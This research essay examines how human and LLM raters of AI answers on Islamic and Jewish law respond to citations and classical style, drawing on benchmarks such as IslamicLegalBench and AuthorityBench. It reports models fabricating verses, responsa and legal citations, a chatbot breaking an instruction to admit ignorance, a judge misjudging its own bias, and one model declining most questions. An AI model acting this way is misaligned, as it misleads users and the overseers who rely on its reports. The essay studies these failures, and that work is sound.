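A preference for varied citations could mislead raters of religious-law answers. Al-Akiti advised checking the latest manuals to find the Shafi'i school's relied-upon opinion, and one reference to the right late manual is better evidence than six references to earlier books. A model trained by raters who prefer variety would learn to give the six references instead.

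### A randomised trial of trust

Votes on existing answers can't show whether the citations themselves caused the preference. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a randomised trial with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were search results for the answer, and for others they were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

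Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving random citations 0.12 points above none.

The second figure is hard to interpret. Citations appeared as bare numerals, and participants could tell random ones from valid ones only by moving the mouse over a numeral to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. For checking to explain the whole gap of 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. It fell much less, as checked answers with random citations had a mean of 7.55. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the rest, especially since the regression overstated the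 certainty of its results by treating each person's ten ratings as independent. The trial is decent evidence that citations raise trust a little and that most people don't check them, but weak evidence that people give lower ratings when citations are bad.

### A jurist with and without the books

Expertise is more likely than access to sources to explain why the researchers voted better. Visitors to Search Arena could open the cited web pages too, so access alone can't explain the difference. SciArena's citations gave an author and a year, and someone who works in a field will often recognise the paper from these and know roughly what is in it. Readers could not recognise a source from the numerals used in the trust trial.

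The source material also differed. SciArena's models worked from passages that a search system had picked for the question, while Search Arena's models could cite anything on the web. Time may also matter. Participants in the trust trial took a median of 17 minutes to answer ten questions and a survey, which is less than two minutes per question. None of these studies varied expertise, access or time while keeping the other two constant, so any prediction about jurists has to be tentative.

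Citations in fiqh and halakha resemble SciArena's more than the bare numerals, because they name a work and usually its author, and a trained reader knows the names. Without books at hand, a Hanafi jurist would still object to a Hanbali manual cited for a Hanafi ruling, or to a biographical dictionary cited for a rule about prayer, but could not tell whether a passage attributed to *al-Hidaya* is really there. The jurist will therefore probably give a citation to a suitable book about the same credit whether or not it supports the claim, as the public did in Search Arena.

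Training would therefore reduce the clumsy citations, which the jurist catches, and keep the plausible ones. The model would then tend to cite the best-known books of the right school with exact-looking references, which would make false ones harder to spot. The invented passage from *Iggerot Moshe* that Genack received was already of this kind.

A jurist with the books at hand could do at least as well as SciArena's researchers, and perhaps better, because a school's manuals are fewer and more settled than a scientific literature. But the books help only if the rater consults them, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that almost none of the scientists they watched deliberately checked citations.

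The reward model may also fail to learn from a jurist's careful checking. If a jurist looks up a reference in the manual and marks the answer down because it is false, the reward model is trained on the low score without seeing the page. The answer may look just like others that scored high. The model can learn that some kinds of citation are riskier than others, but not which particular citation is false.

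### LLM judges

Like a jurist without books, an LLM judge without the sources may have learned a great deal, but it can't look anything up.

Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four such judges, one of which, Skywork, was built as a reward model. All four favored variety more than the human researchers did. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chances by between 5.2 and 7.5 points with the judges, compared with 1.8 with the humans. Skywork marked answers with more citations down by 12.8 points, while two of the judges showed no significant preference about the number of citations. On ResearchQA, the judges did not penalize mismatched references as strongly as the humans did.

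The same researchers then damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the answers. Replacing the years with wrong ones, or shuffling the words in the titles, made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer. Wrong years in the past hurt an answer more than years in the future, although a paper dated in the future is obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered an answer's chances by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. Of these changes, the swap is the closest to citing a real book for something it does not contain, and it had the smallest effect on the judges' choices.

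Two smaller comparisons suggest that LLM judges only roughly match experts. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), an LLM judge gave thirty references an average of 4.02 out of 5, while eleven doctoral students in computer science gave them 3.38. They disagreed most about how recent the references were. Some showed no date, and the judge inferred one where the students could not. Zhao and colleagues found that their best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1 per cent of the time, whereas a second expert agreed with the first 82 per cent of the time. Newer models may match experts more closely.

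*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls a preference for answers with citations, correct or not, "authority bias". In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges for this bias with 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. They added fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In another 500 pairs, the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the right answer.

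| Judge | Wrong answer has citations and jargon | Same pairs, judge warned about the bias | Wrong answer is assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 92.8 |

There is no score for plain versions of both answers, which would be the natural comparison. But both sets of pairs came from the same collection of questions, and the last column shows that the judges could usually recognise the right answer. So the false scholarship probably caused most of the drop, and it lowered Gemma's score to chance level. The warning helped all three judges. Asking a judge to criticise its own verdict helped Claude less than the warning did. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

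An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to raise a model's score by adding references to its answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Putting genuine references on the general subject at the end of each answer lowered the score by 49 per cent, and spreading five to seven more specific ones through the text lowered it by 48 per cent. The judge often described the references as unnecessary.

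The results probably differ because the tasks did. Feuer and colleagues used everyday chatbot requests, many about programming, where a bibliography is out of place, while Yin and colleagues used factual questions, where a source looks like evidence. Answers about religious law normally cite authorities, so a judge has less reason to find citations odd, and I expect results closer to Yin's.

Citations also affect how models treat a claim when they are not comparing answers. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. They tested seven models, each on either the full set or a sample of 15,000 prompts. Every model made more errors on true claims with fabricated citations than on true claims with no citation, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations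 also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

Adding fabricated citations to false claims reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, which suggests that these models became more suspicious of any cited claim, true or false. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors rose on false claims as well. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

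Legal claims were the most resistant, perhaps because legal citations have a distinctive form. Those claims came from American case law, so the result may not hold for the *Minhaj* or the *Shulchan Arukh*. The models in AuthorityBench were also responding to single claims, not scoring answers. A citation can push a judge in either direction depending on the model, so developers need to test each judge separately before using its scores in training.

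### Why classical style signals training

Style is a less obvious marker than citations. A Muslim jurist who writes a fatwa in Arabic may open with praise of God, follow each mention of Muhammad with a blessing, ask God's mercy on the dead scholars quoted, and end with "and God knows best". A rabbi's responsum mixes Hebrew with Aramaic phrases from the Talmud, abbreviates book titles and uses honorifics for earlier authorities. Both use technical terms that people don't usually learn from ordinary conversation.

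Good juristic Arabic is a fair sign that a human author is trained. People learn the style by spending years with the books that contain the rulings, so they tend to learn the law along with it. Suppose 80 per cent of trained writers and 10 per cent of untrained ones can produce it, and a reader thinks an unknown author is equally likely to be trained or untrained. After seeing a page in this style, the reader should put the chance that the author is trained at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent.

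A language model learns classical style from the same books people do, but it can apply that style to any ruling. If it writes classically in 95 per cent of its right answers and 95 per cent of its wrong ones, the style is no evidence that an answer is right, and one that had an even chance of being right before the rater noticed the style still does. A rater who judged the answer as if a human had written it would be far too confident in it.

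Raters might still learn something about a model as a whole from its style, since one that writes poor rabbinic Hebrew was probably trained on little halakha. But training compares several answers by the same model to the same question, so a difference in style between them may be little more than chance. Writing in the manner of the manuals may also help a model recall what they contain, in which case classical answers would be more faithful to them. Testing this would require counting the right and wrong rulings in each style.

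Some terms in the classical style carry legal information. In halakha, *lekhatchila* describes what one should do from the outset, and *bedi'avad* describes what is acceptable once it has been done. An answer that confuses them gives the wrong ruling, even if its Hebrew is excellent. The label *mashhur* in a Shafi'i manual also carries legal information. Raters are right to reward the correct use of such terms, but they may also reward the terms just for how they sound, or mark down a correct answer in plain English because it leaves out the expected blessings.

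### What is known about style and ratings

The evidence from human experts is thin. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes, mainly in engineering, comparing o3 with other strong models. They listed "more professional and precise terminology" among o3's four strengths, along with fuller discussion of the cited papers, clearer structure and wider coverage. These strengths appeared in the same answers, so we can't tell from the votes how much the terminology contributed. Precise terms may also have made the answers better.

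There is more evidence on LLM judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scholarly language either. Yin and colleagues added jargon and fabricated citations at the same time. Their other test suggests that an assertive tone has little effect by itself when the judge knows the answer.

Feuer and colleagues rewrote a model's answers in several ways and measured how far its score fell. It fell by 96 per cent when the tone was sarcastic, but by only 13 per cent when an important fact in each answer was changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error only one. But a ruling on the absent funeral can depend on one condition in one sentence, and a judge with these priorities would take little off the score if that condition was wrong.

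LLM judges may not share the experts' taste for old-fashioned language. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's work, and preferred answers labelled 2025 to those labelled 1950. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent on one dataset, and a Gemini model's by 4 per cent. The paper tested date labels rather than writing style, but a judge that favours recent work might penalise the medieval style of an answer that a jurist would admire.

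None of these studies asked jurists or rabbis to rate the same ruling in two styles.

### A test with paired edits

A developer could run that test fairly cheaply. It would choose questions that a school's books clearly settle and write a right and a wrong answer to each. An editor would then write a plain and a classical version of both answers. For the Hanafi ruling on the absent funeral, the plain version would say that the prayer is not valid without the body. The classical version would say the same with the Arabic terms, the honorifics and the closing formula. Adjudicators would confirm that the edits had not changed the ruling or any of its conditions, for example by turning "not valid" into "disliked". Classical wording takes more space, so the editor would add neutral sentences to the plain version to match the length.

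Each rater should see only one version of each question, since anyone who saw two would guess the purpose. The editor could also vary the citations, so that some versions have none, some have citations that support the answer, and the rest have citations that don't. Some raters would have the relevant pages in front of them and others would work from memory. This would separate the effect of access to the sources from the effect of expertise, which the studies of science and web search did not do.

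The number of ratings is manageable. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point effect of style at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 251

ratings for each style, or about 500 in total. Finding out whether style helps wrong answers more than right ones takes about four times as many, because that is a difference between two differences. Twenty scholars could supply 2,000 ratings by scoring a hundred answers each, which at two minutes an answer is less than three and a half hours' work. Raters who check the references would need much longer, so that part of the test would have to be smaller. Repeated ratings by the same scholar are not fully independent, and a careful analysis would allow for this.

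The result would replace the invented weight in the worked example with a measured one. Suppose a correct ruling adds 2 points to the rating, classical style adds 1 and unsupported citations add 1.5. A wrong answer with only one of these markers would still rate below a plain correct answer, but a wrong answer with both would rate half a point above it. If style and citations added almost nothing once a rater knows the ruling, the developer could worry less about them on familiar questions and concentrate on the obscure ones.

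The reward model can then score the same pairs with almost no extra effort. If classical style raises the scholars' ratings by half a point but the reward model's scores by two, the exaggeration arose after the scholars gave their ratings, and asking them to rate more carefully would not remove it.

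## How often do models invent scripture, hadith and jurists' opinions?

Raters' preference for citations does little harm if the citations are nearly always genuine. In Islamic law, estimates of how often models get citations wrong range from "rare" to more than 70 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different errors. In Jewish law, the evidence consists of individual reports.

### Six ways a citation can fail

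A fabricated citation refers to a text that does not exist, like the paragraph of *Iggerot Moshe* that an AI model produced for Genack. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025), some models tested on inheritance law justified their answers with verses that are not in the Qur'an. These were mainly open-source models, which anyone can download and run, according to *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026).

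A misattributed text is real but credited to the wrong person. In one of Ziani's examples, the Arabic model Fanar attributed a Qur'anic prayer to the prophet Hud, but the speaker in the verse (7:89) is the prophet Shu'ayb. A reader who recognises the words may not notice that the name is wrong. In law, crediting a Hanafi jurist's opinion to a Maliki is the same mistake, and it assigns the ruling to the wrong school.

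A weak hadith presented as sound is harder to classify as false. Hadith critics grade each report largely by the reliability of the people who passed it on. Many rate the familiar saying "Seek knowledge, even in China" as weak or forged. A model that introduced it with "The Prophet said" would be quoting words that appear in old books, but would mislead anyone who relied on them.

An unsupported citation points to a real text that does not say what the answer claims. A model would make this error if it cited al-Nawawi's general permission for the absent funeral prayer as permission for a man who skipped a funeral in his own town.

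The other two errors make answers hard to check. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found many answers that credited an opinion to "scholars" without naming any, and many with a missing or incomplete reference. One answer quoted the saying that God loves kindness in all matters and cited only the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, each of which contains thousands of hadiths.

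A rater can often catch a fabricated text by searching for it, if a digital copy of the book exists. To catch a misattribution, the rater has to check the page, and to catch a citation that doesn't support the claim, the rater has to understand the law on that page. A claim that "many scholars hold" a view is hard to disprove because it names no one. A developer who penalises only fabricated citations could therefore end up with a model that refers vaguely to "scholars" and is no more faithful than before.

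### Nine models and 38 books

The broadest test is IslamicLegalBench, which Elmahjub and colleagues published in February 2026. An associate professor of Islamic law drew 271 questions and answers from 38 books, dating from the eighth century to modern times. The books belong to seven schools: the four Sunni schools, the Shi'i Twelver and Zaydi schools, and the Zahiri school, known for its literal reading of texts. The team turned these questions and answers into 718 test questions of 13 types, from naming a book's author to applying a rule to new facts. The models received details such as the book's title, author and school, but not its text, and could not search for it.

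OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct, wrong or a refusal. Two experts in Islamic law independently graded 140 of the answers to the harder questions. Their agreement on the scores was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The table gives percentages for each model after it was given some worked examples. The third column of figures covers questions that ask for a list of legal conditions, and the fourth covers questions about which jurists an author mentions.

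| Model | Correct, all tasks | Hallucination, all tasks | Hallucination, listing conditions | Hallucination, naming jurists | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 21 | 35 | 41 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 19 | 47 | 24 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 28 | 47 | 42 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 62 | 28 | 59 | 47 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54 | 34 | 68 | 53 | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49 | 38 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
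| Llama 4 Maverick | 47 | 32 | 53 | 53 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 59 | 76 | 64 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 57 | 74 | 64 | 73 |

GPT-5 did best, with 67.65 per cent correct and 21.25 per cent hallucination. These figures give the 13 question types equal weight, so a type with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 gets 77 per cent right and hallucinates on 17 per cent. But the 267 questions, which ask whether a book covers a given topic, inflate the scores. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98 per cent of them right, perhaps because the answer was nearly always yes. Without those questions, GPT-5 gets 67 per cent right and hallucinates on 24 per cent, close to the published result.

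The scoring rules count every wrong answer as a hallucination, along with any partly correct answer that contains something invented. Putting a book in the wrong century therefore counts, even if the model cites no false source. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers is 13.7 per cent, so around two thirds of its hallucinations may be ordinary mistakes with no invented source.

The 83 questions about jurists come closest to measuring false attribution. One question, for example, is whether an author mentions any other jurist's opinion on contracts to manufacture goods and, if so, whose. On average, the nine models answered 31 per cent of the 83 questions correctly and hallucinated on 49 per cent.

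The models did even worse on questions about conditions, averaging 26 per cent correct and 58 per cent hallucination. One question was about the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. These conditions decide whether a contract is valid, just as the condition about the town decides whether a Shafi'i may pray for an absent person.

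The last column covers 51 questions containing a false statement. One describes *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one and asks what is typically Maliki about its organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92 per cent of the false statements. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent, and the weaker ones wrote analyses of the book's supposed Maliki features. A user who misremembers where a ruling comes from could receive a detailed confirmation of the mistake.

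### Why explanations scored better than lists

The experts ranked listing conditions as a moderate task and explaining the reason behind a rule as a hard one. The models did better on the hard task, averaging 64 per cent correct on reasons and 26 per cent on conditions. GPT-5 scored 76 per cent on the easy task types, 54 per cent on the moderate ones and 65 per cent on the hard ones.

Elmahjub and colleagues attribute this to what each task requires. A model that has absorbed the general principles of Islamic contract law can work out a plausible reason for a rule even if the book in question wasn't in its training data. But it has to recall which conditions a particular jurist listed, and if it can't, it tends to fill the list with conditions that sound right. Long reasoning can therefore make a model look competent when it can't recall the text exactly.

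When asked why the Hanafis generally forbid selling one debt for another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a long analysis that mentioned uncertainty, the lack of immediate possession and the risk of disguised interest, and the answer received full marks. A reader impressed by that answer has little reason to doubt the same model's list of conditions for a different contract.

The scoring probably widened the gap. An answer gets full marks if it contains every core element of the reference answer, and minor additions don't lower the score. An answer that offers four reasons for a rule therefore has more chances to include the required ones than an answer that offers two. But an additional condition changes the law and counts as an error. The hallucination rates for the hard tasks may also be unreliable. On 17 questions about legal maxims, GPT-5 gave four wrong answers but had only one recorded hallucination,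 although under the rules every wrong answer counts as one.

Scholars who rate open-ended answers could easily make the same allowance, because a fluent account of a rule's purpose contains many correct statements they can approve of, while a wrong condition takes up only one line.

### What ordinary users received

Akbar and colleagues ran a less controlled study, in which participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put everyday questions about Islam to AI tools of their choice, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The researchers prepared fifty questions in ten sets and based their conclusions on the five sets with complete responses.

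Incomplete citations appeared much more often than invented ones. Missing hadith numbers, unnamed scholars and blended opinions from different schools were "common". References that looked authentic but could not be traced were "rare". On a five-point scale, the tools scored about 4.4 for explaining the Qur'an but about 2.1 for fiqh. ChatGPT scored 4.7 for fluency and 3.0 for the completeness of its citations.

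The rate of invention was low partly because many questions asked about honesty, patience, charity or intentions, subjects on which nearly every introduction to Islam quotes the same few texts. A model asked about intentions, for example, can quote "Actions are judged by intentions", one of the most quoted hadiths, instead of inventing one. It has no such familiar text to quote when asked about an exception in a late Maliki manual.

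Incomplete references can also hide invented ones. A reader can check a numbered hadith by looking it up, but if an answer gives only "reported in Sahih Muslim", the reader has to search the whole collection, and a failed search may only mean that the wording differs. Akbar and colleagues don't name the model versions, and they report frequencies in words instead of counts, so readers can't convert their "rare" into a percentage.

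In one of their examples, two people asked the same question about faith on two phones and received broadly similar answers with different references. One answer relied mainly on established Islamic websites and hadith collections, the other on a mixture that included social media and discussion forums. A developer who checks the references in one answer therefore can't assume that the next user will see the same ones.

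### Errors in a working library

*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes errors that staff of the Digital Maktaba project encountered in their work on an AI-assisted catalogue of a Palermo library's Arabic-script collection. These include fabricated hadiths, but most of the detailed examples concern classification. ChatGPT sorted biographies of Muhammad into "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani", categories that have no basis in Islamic bibliography. Another model filed a passage mentioning Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali under Christians living in Muslim lands. All three were companions of Muhammad who later led the Muslim community.

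These reports give no rates, since nobody recorded how many correct results the models produced alongside the errors. But they show that models invent more than quotations. A made-up category looks like a fact about how Muslim scholars organised their books, and if it enters a catalogue, later researchers may cite it in good faith.

The project also built a chatbot for Islamic literature from GPT-4 in 2024 and instructed it to say "I don't know" when it lacked enough information. It frequently speculated anyway, and in one recorded case it admitted breaking the instruction only after the user objected. El Ganadi also mentions fabricated chains of transmission, the lists of narrators meant to let a scholar trace a hadith back to its source. A false chain is particularly damaging because it fakes the evidence a specialist would use to test the hadith.

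### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Akbar and colleagues counted a missing hadith number as a problem. IslamicLegalBench usually wouldn't have penalized that, though it did count a wrong date as a hallucination. Reference answers also affect the results. In a set of 600 Arabic questions that Ziani used, one asks which verse makes fasting obligatory. Fanar answered 2:185, which is defensible because that verse also commands fasting in Ramadan, but it didn't match the reference answer, 2:183. A single expert wrote the reference answers for IslamicLegalBench, so an omission there could likewise cause a correct condition to be recorded as a hallucination.

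Of the 600 answers in the same set, 341 (57 per cent) are labelled as hallucinated. That share may be a poor guide to Fanar's usual error rate on Islamic questions. People who build a set to test error detectors want plenty of errors in it, and Ziani does not explain how the answers were chosen.

The task can matter as much as the definition. Akbar and colleagues report results from IslamicMMLU, a multiple-choice test of 10,013 questions on the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh. GPT-5 scored 89.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.2 per cent, both more than 20 points above their results on IslamicLegalBench. A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options, so the model has no opportunity to make one up.

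Multiple-choice scores also leave out the model's reasons. QIAS, a 2025 contest on inheritance law, asked models to choose one of six options. *MAWARITH* (2026) points out that the organisers did not check the legal justification for the choice. A model could work out a widow's share correctly, support it with a verse that doesn't exist, and lose no marks.

The third reason is the choice of model. On the inheritance questions that Bouchekif and colleagues used, o3 answered 93.4 per cent correctly, while Llama, Mistral and the Arabic models Fanar and ALLaM all scored below 50. This fits the finding that invented verses came mainly from open-source models. A developer can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

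Models also improve quickly. On IslamicMMLU, OpenAI's scores rose from 39.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 59.6 for GPT-4, 77.3 for GPT-4o and 89.9 for GPT-5. Elmahjub and colleagues ran their tests in the second half of 2025, and stronger models have come out since, so their figures are probably too pessimistic for the best current models. The gap between explanations and exact conditions may last longer, because general principles appear in thousands of texts and a minor condition may appear in only a few.

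### What is known about Jewish law

For halakha, the clearest case is still Genack's, which is one rabbi's account of one request to one AI model, though Genack did check the book. It shows that a model can fabricate a responsum, but not how often this happens, and people are more likely to write about a fabricated source than about correct ones.

There seems to be no systematic count of invented sources in halakha comparable to IslamicLegalBench. The rates for Islamic law are no substitute, since models may have been trained on more or less of the rabbinic literature, in Hebrew or in translation. The way rabbis cite could also matter, because a reference to a volume, section and number is easy to check with the book at hand but also easy to imitate.

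A rabbi could make a first count quickly by putting questions from several areas of halakha to a model, collecting the first hundred references and looking up every one. If ten were fabricated, the true rate on similar questions would plausibly be between roughly 5 and 18 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but a developer could use it to decide whether raters need to check references routinely. The rabbi should record misattributed and unsupported citations separately, because a real responsum on the wrong subject would pass a check only for whether the text exists.

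### Missing knowledge

A model can invent a source simply because it never learned the right one, even before anyone has rated its answers. Wen and colleagues, for instance, found fabricated evidence in their reading model's answers before they began the training that made it more convincing.

The clearest evidence that missing knowledge matters comes from secular law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three models which article of a law governs a given matter. Half the questions were about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which is widely discussed online. The other half were about Saudi Arabia's much newer data protection law. Every question had an Arabic and an English version, and the models could always answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

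When asked directly for an article of the GDPR, the models were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time. For the Saudi law, they gave a false article 60 to 77 per cent of the time. The language of the question made no consistent difference. The models and instructions were the same for both laws, so the gap must come from the laws themselves, most likely from how much text about each one the models had seen in training.

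The false citations were also plausible. Where the Saudi law had a relevant article, 40 per cent of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. The models' stated confidence in their false citations averaged 91 per cent, so a developer could not have filtered them out using stated confidence. Alrajeh found the highest rate, 67 per cent of nine answers, on deadlines that exist only in the regulations issued under the Saudi law, which the models attributed to articles of the law itself. Citing Karo instead of Isserles for the ban on rice at Passover would be a similar mistake.

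IslamicLegalBench supports the same conclusion. Showing the models worked examples changed their average score by only about 0.1 points. Examples can teach a model how to set out an answer but can't supply the contents of a particular Hanafi manual. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models on far more of the legal literature.

### Answering without knowing

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a model that doesn't know can say so. The rate of false references is a product of two things:

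false references = share of questions the model can't answer × share of those on which it gives a reference anyway.

If a model can't answer 40 per cent of questions and invents a reference for nine tenths of those, 36 per cent of its answers contain a false reference. Halving the share of questions it can't answer would reduce this to 18 per cent. Teaching it to guess half as often would have the same effect and wouldn't require any more books.

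Comparing two models in IslamicLegalBench comes close to a natural experiment on the second factor. On the questions about which jurists an author mentions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 each got 29 of 83 right. Claude declined to answer 22 and hallucinated on 20, while Grok-4 declined none and hallucinated on 39, almost twice as many.

Abstaining can go too far. Elmahjub and colleagues note that on FiqhQA, the test by Atif and colleagues, a Gemini model declined 90 per cent of the questions and got only 1 per cent wrong. Such a model would mislead few people but also help few. Abstaining also depends partly on knowledge, since a model can recognise that a rule is missing from a law only if it has learned that law fairly well. Some of Alrajeh's questions were about articles that don't exist, and the models correctly identified these 89 per cent of the time for the GDPR and 50 per cent for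 the Saudi law.

Training on ratings could strengthen a model's tendency to answer when it doesn't know. Suppose scholars give 8 out of 10 to an answer whose reference seems correct, 2 to one whose reference they find to be false, and 4 to "I don't know". If they catch half of the false references, a model whose references are all false averages 5, which is more than it would get for saying "I don't know". If they catch 90 per cent, guessing still scores higher on average as long as slightly more than a quarter of the model's references are right. Scholars could change this by raising the mark for "I don't know", lowering the mark for a false reference, or checking more references.

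OpenAI researchers whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite make the same general argument, that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose penalizing confident errors heavily and giving partial credit to models that abstain when unsure.

None of the measurements in religious law can show how much of the problem comes from ratings. Claude and Grok-4 differ in their training texts, their design and probably much else, as well as in how their developers rewarded uncertainty. The errors at the Palermo library and the answers that users collected in Australia and Britain all came from finished products. The data support missing knowledge as a cause and show that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess, but they don't show that raters taught the models to guess.

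A developer could test whether training on scholars' ratings makes a model invent more references by comparing the model before and after that training. Both versions would answer the same questions about obscure points in the manuals, and both could always answer "I don't know". Multiple-choice questions on the same points would show whether the model's knowledge had changed. If it had not, but the trained version gave more false references and admitted ignorance less often, the training would be responsible. A third version, trained on ratings from scholars who had looked up every reference, would show whether checking prevents the increase.

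## Why do models list every school's view when asked for one?

A model that doesn't know a school's ruling can guess, admit that it doesn't know, or list what several schools hold. Suppose a Maliki user asks whether his school lets him pray the funeral prayer for an uncle who died abroad. The table shows two possible answers.

| Direct answer | Survey answer |
|---|---|
| No. The Maliki school does not prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person. It regards Muhammad's prayer for the Negus as particular to him. | Scholars differ on this. Some accept the prayer because Muhammad prayed for the Negus. Others hold that this was particular to him. Both views have evidence behind them, so you may wish to consult a scholar you trust. |

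Everything in the second answer is true, but the user still doesn't know what his school holds. A survey answer lists several schools' views when the user asked for one school's ruling. This one also leaves out which schools hold which view, so the user can't find the Maliki ruling in the list. Labelling the views correctly requires knowledge of that ruling, whereas a model can write "scholars differ" about almost anything.

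### When a survey answer pays

Suppose raters give 1 for a wrong answer, 2 for a partly correct one and 3 for a fully correct one. A model that gives a single ruling, with probability p of being right, can expect a score of

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Suppose raters give a correct ruling 3 and a wrong one 1. A model that commits to one ruling, with probability p of being right, can expect a score of 1 + 2p, which is 1.8 at 40 per cent confidence. A survey answer contains the right ruling next to a wrong one, so a rater may well call it partly correct and give it 2. The survey then has the higher expected score whenever confidence is below 50 per cent. More generally, if raters give surveys a score of s, surveying scores better when p is below (s − 1)/2. A rater who admires the breadth of a survey and gives it 2.5 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and one who gives it 1 removes the incentive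 to survey.

Training could spread the habit of listing every school's view even though a right ruling scores higher than a survey. Say the model answers one question ten times, with five surveys scoring 2 each, two right rulings scoring 3 and three wrong rulings scoring 1. The average is 1.9, so each survey is 0.1 above average, each right ruling 1.1 above and each wrong ruling 0.9 below. Enough training on this question will favour the right ruling. But Yue and Vance found that preferences about form carry over to new questions far better than corrections do. As a group, the single rulings scored below average and the surveys above it, so the model may carry the habit of surveying over to new questions.

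Using raters from different schools gives the model a second incentive to list every view. Suppose a developer hires one rater from each Sunni school, and each rater marks answers by the school they know best, even when the question names another. A direct "no" to the question about the uncle gets 3 from the Maliki and Hanafi raters and 1 from the other two, for an average of 2. A survey includes every rater's school, so it is the better choice if it scores above 2. If all four schools gave different rulings, a direct answer would average 1.5, and a survey would score higher even if the model were certain of the Maliki ruling. When three schools agree against one, the majority's ruling averages 2.5, and training would push the model to give that ruling to followers of the fourth school. A developer can avoid this by sending each answer to raters from the school that the question names.

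Models may also have learned to list every school's view before anyone rated their answers. Much of the reference literature sets out the four schools' positions side by side, and a model that learned fiqh from such books would have picked up the format too. Some developers also want these lists. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes "multiple scholarly views" among the features of Ansari Chat, an assistant that answers from the Qur'an and hadith.

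*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested how well assistants counsel Muslims on personal dilemmas. In a one-page guide, Kadous and Olsen instruct models never to rule definitively on disputed matters, and to acknowledge the disagreement and refer the user to a scholar. This is reasonable advice for a general counsellor, but the disagreement over the funeral prayer for an absent person is only between schools. A model that followed the guide literally would withhold a ruling that the Maliki school settled long ago. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes.

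### FiqhQA

Models answer FiqhQA's questions about a named school's ruling in their own words, so they can list every school's view instead of giving only the one requested. Atif and colleagues took rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage. GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, which native Arabic speakers reviewed. GPT-4o then translated them into English, and people checked the translations. The set has 120 questions, each answered for four schools in two languages, which makes 960 question-answer pairs.

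Six models answered every question. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it contradicted the reference answer, 2 if it partly agreed and partly disagreed with it, and 3 if it meant the same. The table gives percentages, with English before the slash and Arabic after it. The first four columns of figures show the share of fully correct answers for each school.

| Model | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | All: correct | All: partly correct | All: wrong |
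|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
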